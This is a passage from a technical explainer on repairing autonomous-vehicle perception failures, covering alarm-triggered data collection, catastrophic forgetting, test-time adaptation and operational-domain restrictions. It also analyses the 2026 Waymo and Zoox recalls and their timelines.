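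FORTRESS, a later system by Ganai and several members of the same team, was designed to remove the wait by doing the slow reasoning before the alarm (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). During normal operation, a vision-language model regularly looks for fallback locations, such as empty flat roofs for a drone or a vacant road shoulder for a car, and FORTRESS stores their coordinates. A language model also lists general dangers in advance, such as being near a person or in high heat. When the alarm comes, a fast planner looks for a route to a stored location that avoids places whose descriptions are unusually similar to one of the dangers.

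In three tests of telling safe descriptions from unsafe ones, the best versions of FORTRESS scored 0.97, 0.90 and 0.90 for balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes. Asking a language model directly scored at most 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87. However, the best FORTRESS score came from a different text-embedding model in each test. The model that scored 0.97 on boats scored only 0.73 on data from a walking robot, so a designer who had to choose one in advance could easily do worse than by asking a language model directly. In the vehicle test, even the best version missed about one in six unsafe descriptions.

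Both systems are much better suited to a car that detects its surroundings correctly but cannot interpret them than to one with a perception alarm. AESOP's language model uses a description based on the camera image, so if the description omits a pedestrian on the shoulder, the model may still choose to stop there. FORTRESS depends on object detectors and depth sensors both before and after the alarm. Its stored locations can also go out of date, since a shoulder that was empty ten seconds ago may now hold a broken-down van. Before the car drives to a stored location, a sensor unaffected by the fault should confirm that the space is still free.

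## Repairing the perception system after the event

A fallback controller or a wider margin protects people within seconds of an alarm but leaves the perception system unchanged. Other cars in the fleet usually run the same software, so the next one to meet a similar scene will probably make the same mistake. Repairing the system can remove the cause of the mistake, but it takes weeks or months and protects only later trips.

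### From the alarm to a training set

To capture the moments before an alarm, the car can keep the last half-minute or so of sensor data in a buffer that it continuously overwrites, and save the contents when the alarm goes off. The recording should also include the perception output, the planned trajectory and the software version, which engineers need to tell whether the detector or the planner failed.

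A noisy monitor, such as that of Yatbaz and colleagues at its sensitive setting, would save data from most of every drive. The carmaker therefore needs a second filter, which might merge successive frames of the same event and prioritise faults that affected the car's plan.

People or software then label what was really there, using better information than the car had at the time. Later frames often provide this information. If the detector missed a pedestrian at 40 m but found her at 15 m, offline software can trace her movement backwards and label her in the earlier frames. Labels can also be wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found when they checked the apparent misses of their lidar algorithm. Ferreira and colleagues list label noise, inadequate testing and bad model maintenance among the threats that arise during development, so a careless repair can add new faults.

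Engineers also have to find the cause before they retrain anything. If the model has no category for dogs, they need to add one. If the training data contains too few overturned lorries, they need more examples. If mud covered the lens, the car may need a better way to clean it. If the detector was right but the planner did not use its output, more training images will not help.

A single clip rarely settles the cause. In June 2026 a car belonging to the robotaxi company Zoox drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, which nobody had cordoned off with cones. The smoke, the missing cones or the combination could have been decisive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that Zoox spent from 22 June to 8 July investigating the root cause and looking for similar events. It found none. (A Part 573 report is the form on which a manufacturer notifies the US regulator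 of a defect, so it gives the company's own account.)

### Faults that alarms leave out

A maker that collects data only when an alarm goes off learns little about the faults its monitor misses. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 perception faults in a month. Half occur in heavy rain, and the monitor catches 95% of these. The other half are single pedestrians missed in clear weather, and the monitor catches only 10% of these. The maker then adds 475 rain clips to the training set but only 50 clear-weather clips.

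Suppose retraining on these clips removes 80% of the rain faults and 10% of the clear-weather ones.

| | Rain faults | Clear-weather faults | All faults | Faults with an alarm | Faults without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 525 | 475 |
| After retraining | 100 | 450 | 550 | 140 | 410 |

A maker that counts only faults with an alarm would see a 73% reduction, but total faults have fallen by 45%. The unchanged monitor now misses three quarters of the remaining faults, up from just under half. Retraining on alarms therefore makes alarms a less reliable guide to the remaining faults.

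Weighting can partly restore the balance. If a type of fault has a probability π of entering the data, engineers can count each example of it 1/π times, so each of the 50 clear-weather clips would count ten times. But they can estimate π only if they know how many faults the monitor missed, and weighting can't correct for a type of fault that the monitor never detects.

Random recording avoids this bias but finds very few faults. At the rate assumed earlier, one harmful fault in 100,000 one-second windows, a random sample of 10,000 windows has about a 10% chance of containing one. Makers therefore also need triggers that do not depend on the monitor, such as hard braking, disagreement between sensors or a request for remote help. Reports from people are useful too. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a Bay Area couple's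 account of a Waymo that sped through a construction zone with police following it.

### How retraining can erase old skills

A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so training on new examples can change its output for old ones. When the network gets much worse at what it could do before, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A detector with only two weights is enough to show the mechanism. It gives each object the score

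s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and reports an obstacle if s is above 0.6. The first feature, x₁, is 1 if the object has an upright shape, and x₂ is 1 if it has the texture of spray. After training in dry weather, the weights are (1, 0). A pedestrian on a dry road has the features (1, 0) and scores 1, which is correct. An upright cloud of spray has the features (1, 1) and also scores 1, so the car brakes for nothing.

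The engineers collect the false alarms and train only on these spray clouds, with a target score of 0. Both features are present in every example, so each training step lowers both weights equally, and training ends at (0.5, −0.5). The cloud now scores 0, but the pedestrian on the dry road scores 0.5, so the detector misses her, even though the original fault had nothing to do with pedestrians or dry roads.

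If the engineers mix old examples with the new ones, a method called replay, training ends at (1, −1), where the pedestrian scores 1 and the cloud scores 0. The detector could always have scored both correctly, and it began to get the pedestrian wrong only because the new data left her out.

Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. It minimises

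L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²,

where L_new is the error on the new data, w_i* is the old value of weight i, F_i measures that weight's importance to the old task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dry-road pedestrian depends only on the first weight, so F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. Training again ends at (1, −1), this time without the old recordings. Real networks have millions of weights, most of which matter to several tasks, so the protection is much less complete.

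Neither method helps the detector find a pedestrian standing in spray. Her features are (1, 1), the same as the cloud's, so the repaired detector also gives her a score of 0. The detector found her before the repair only because it reported every upright shape, so this loss is not strictly forgetting. To tell her from the cloud, the detector needs another feature or another sensor. A maker that retrains a detector to ignore phantoms should also test it on real people in the same weather.

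To measure forgetting, engineers compare performance on the old conditions before and after the update:

forgetting = a_before − a_after,

where a is, for example, the share of pedestrians detected on dry roads. In the two-weight example it is 100 percentage points. They should calculate it separately for each important condition, because an improvement in rain can hide a loss at night. The 2026 recall reports on robotaxis describe what the updates improve but give no results for situations the old software already handled, so they do not show whether any update caused forgetting.

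Retraining is still often a better long-term way to handle bad weather than restoring each image during use, as the drone tests in synthetic fog suggested.

### Testing and releasing the update

A regression test runs the new software on situations the old software handled, to find new mistakes. Suppose the old version fails in 200 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the new one fails in 150. The new version may have corrected 90 failures and introduced 40. Engineers need to examine those 40 individually, because missing one child is worse than missing several parked cars.

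Ferreira and colleagues point out that validating the complete operational design domain is impossible because sensor data can vary in too many ways. Recorded traffic also does not react when the new software brakes earlier or chooses another lane, so the maker needs a closed-loop simulator or a test track to test those reactions. It can also run the new version in the background on cars that the old version drives, and compare the two.

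The monitor also needs retesting. If it reads the detector's internal activations, retraining the detector can change what those activations mean. If its alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, the maker needs new failures to calibrate it. Calibration may take far less data than retraining, as the taxiing aircraft used 100 calibration runs and 40,000 training images. But if retraining halves the failure rate, the maker needs twice as much driving to collect the same number of failures.

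A staged release limits the harm from undetected faults in an update. Suppose an update introduces a fault that occurs once in 1,000 vehicle-days. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the maker needs about 3,000 vehicle-days. If it installs the update on 5% of a fleet of 3,871 cars, that takes about 15 days. The whole fleet would reach 3,000 vehicle-days in about 19 hours, but would then have almost four incidents a day while engineers were still studying the first.

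After releasing a fix, the maker has to check that the original problem is gone. Some Zoox cars braked hard without need, and the company's update had reached all affected cars by 7 November 2024. NHTSA closed its investigation partly because Zoox's data showed that the update had resolved the incidents.

### Adapting during the drive

A car could avoid the wait for a release by changing its own network on the road. Researchers call this test-time adaptation. The mildest form leaves the learned weights alone and updates only the statistics with which the network normalises its internal signals:

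z = (x − μ)/σ,

where μ is the signal's average and σ its spread.

Suppose that in daylight μ = 100 and σ = 20, and a pedestrian produces a signal of 130, so z = 1.5. At dusk μ falls to 60 and σ to 10, and she produces a signal of 75. With the daylight statistics, z is −1.25 and the network may not recognise her. With the dusk statistics, z is 1.5 again. Recalculating the statistics is fast and requires no labels.

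The same update can go wrong if the recent images are unusual for another reason. If the car waits behind a white lorry that fills its view, μ may rise to 180 while σ falls to 10. When the lorry moves off, a pedestrian who produces a value of 130 has a z of −5, and the car may not recognise her until the statistics recover.

Stronger forms of adaptation also change weights, which requires some signal to replace the missing labels. A common choice is the network's own confidence. For a detector that gives a probability p that an object is a pedestrian, the entropy

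H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the detector becomes more certain. Training to reduce H therefore makes the detector more decisive. If z now stands for the raw score behind the probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), each update with step size η changes it to

z + η·z·p(1 − p).

The updates raise a positive score and lower a negative one, whether or not the score is right. Suppose a real pedestrian at the kerb starts with p = 0.40. With η = 1, ten updates applied directly to her score lower p to 0.10. The updates have made the detector more confident in its error, so a monitor that raises an alarm at low confidence is less likely to do so.

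Adaptation can also train the network on labels from a more slowly changing copy of itself, or reward it for giving consistent results in successive frames. Both methods reduce random errors, but if the detector misses the same pedestrian in every frame, the copy probably misses her too and the results are still consistent. Correcting a persistent error requires information from outside the network. A lidar could detect a solid object at the kerb, and Filos and colleagues describe a version of their planner that gets feedback from an expert driver when its uncertainty is high.

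Adaptation can also cause forgetting. After an hour in fog, the network may have changed so much that it performs worse in clear weather. A manufacturer can limit how far the weights move and restore the released version at the start of each trip, but restoring it also discards whatever the car learned correctly.

Changing the network also weakens the earlier safety evidence. If a maker tests one version for a million kilometres without a certain type of failure, it can be 95% confident that the rate of that failure is below about three per million kilometres under the same conditions. That figure applies only to the version tested. If 3,871 cars each adapt separately, there may be 3,871 untested versions. The neural Simplex design, which also retrains during operation, limits the danger by keeping a simple controller in reserve, but that controller needs correct information about obstacles.

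The maker could instead test the whole adaptation procedure, including its limits and resets, on many long recordings with changing weather and light. These tests would cover every version the procedure is likely to produce, provided road conditions resemble those in the recordings. Without such tests, an adapted copy should run only in the background, without controlling the car.

### Restricting where the car may drive

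While engineers work on a repair, the operator can narrow the operational design domain to keep its cars away from the conditions in which they failed. This takes hours instead of weeks, and the operator can do it before anyone fully understands the cause.

Suppose a fault causes λ incidents a day across a fleet. The operator imposes a restriction after T_r days that excludes a share c of the dangerous situations, and the repair arrives after T_f days. The expected number of incidents before the repair is

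N = λ[T_r + (1 − c)(T_f − T_r)].

A rough restriction on the first day can prevent more incidents than a precise one two weeks later. If a fleet has one incident a week and is repaired after 29 days, it would have 4.1 incidents without a restriction. If the operator excluded 90% of the dangerous situations after one day, the fleet would have 0.5 incidents. Excluding the same 90% after 17 days would leave 2.6, while excluding only half of them after one day would leave 2.1.

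The operator must be able to recognise the dangerous condition before a car reaches it. It can check the weather forecast or a list of planned roadworks, but it has no forecast of where a detector will miss a pedestrian on a clear day. Passengers also lose part of the service under the restriction.

### The 2026 recalls

In 2026 Waymo and Zoox filed recalls that show how long these steps take in practice. None of the accounts establishes that a perception monitor raised an alarm, and only some of the failures were in perception.

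On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Because the car had detected the water, it failed mainly in how it responded. Perhaps it could not judge the depth, but it did not need to know the depth to stop. Its reaction resembles a graded response scheme that lacks the last step, which is stopping.

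Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. On 24 April it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and on 6 May it was still developing the final remedy.

On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a perception failure. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. But on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

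Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to its system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The CBS report mentions only the failure to recognise closures and construction zones. The two causes need different repairs, because better recognition does not help a car that recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid something else.

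The second restriction, imposed after a meeting on 19 May, was to last until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. The company began updating the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The update improves recognition, changes the priorities and improves the car's response to uncertainty by making it slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

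The Zoox car entered the fire scene on 20 June, braked hard while trying to steer away and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker. Zoox writes that its software may not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke, but doesn't separate how much of the fault lay in detection and how much in response. In its letter, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), NHTSA puts detection first and treats the car's entry into the smoke as the result. The late braking shows that the car eventually reacted, but not what it reacted to.

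On 7 July, Zoox decided to recall 105 vehicles, and it then strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from fires. The report that NHTSA received on 8 July already mentions these stronger measures, so they came 17 or 18 days after the incident. The new software followed on 15 July. Campbell (2026) notes in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* that the recall came soon after NHTSA had called on autonomous vehicle companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies.

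Another Waymo car stopped for an officer directing traffic, then lost sight of the officer, moved forward and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative source than the regulator's reports, dates the crash to 8 May. The car had perceived and obeyed the signal at first, so it probably failed to remember that the order still applied. Waymo began sending out updates in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to the same article.

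On 19 November, Waymo filed the hand-signal recall and another for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. The recall papers for the second list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Each recall appears to cover the entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The published accounts do not make clear whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove in anyway.

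This time a California regulator imposed the first restriction, barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in the week before the filing and calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. It still had no software remedy on 30 November.

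| Fault | Type of failure | Incident | Restriction | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | Mainly response | 20 April | 20 April | In development on 6 May |
| Construction zones | Perception, response or both | 11 and 19 April, 18 May | After the April events; again after 18 May | 16 to 29 June |
| Heavy smoke | Mainly perception, in NHTSA's wording | 20 June | 7 or 8 July | 15 July |
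| Hand signals | Probably memory of the signal | 8 May | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November |
| Closed freeway lanes | Not settled | 1 October to 9 November | Mid-November | None by 30 November |

A company may file a recall months after it has repaired the fault. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an earlier perception fault, in which cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed. Waymo released an update in November 2024 and had installed it on all affected vehicles by late December. It filed the recall in May 2025 because US law requires one even when the company has already fixed the defect.

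### Whether the repairs worked

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the construction problem from earlier in the year as similar to the one behind the November recall. The incident counts do not show whether the June repair failed. The June report lists 13 cars that entered construction zones over 38 days, and the November recall lists 11 incidents over 40 days. Neither gives the distance driven on freeways or the number of closures the cars met, so the incident rate may have fallen, risen or stayed the same.

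The incidents also came in groups, perhaps because several cars met the same closure. The 13 spring cases fell on only three days, or about one day in 13. If the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, an unchanged fault would produce a gap of 38 days or more only about 5% of the time, so 38 days without an incident would be a reasonable test of the repair. The November recall lists no incidents before 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway driving began to resume. If there were none in those weeks, the repair would have passed that test in August. Waymo may have driven less on freeways in the summer, a later update may have brought the problem back, or the autumn closures may have exposed a different fault.

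For Zoox, the absence of further incidents is even weaker evidence. Its software had been on the road for 58 days when the only known smoke incident occurred. If the true rate were one incident in 58 days, reaching the same level of confidence would take about 174 days without an incident, and a rate estimated from one event could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Tests with artificial smoke could provide evidence much sooner.

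Waymo's school-bus recall is a clearer reason for concern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had initially reacted to the bus, so the failure was largely one of response. Waymo released an update in late 2025, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

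The period after that update was long and the fleet was growing, so the count could have risen somewhat even if each car had improved. To judge a repair, the regulator needs to know how many stopped school buses or closed lanes the cars met before and after the update, and how many times they responded wrongly.
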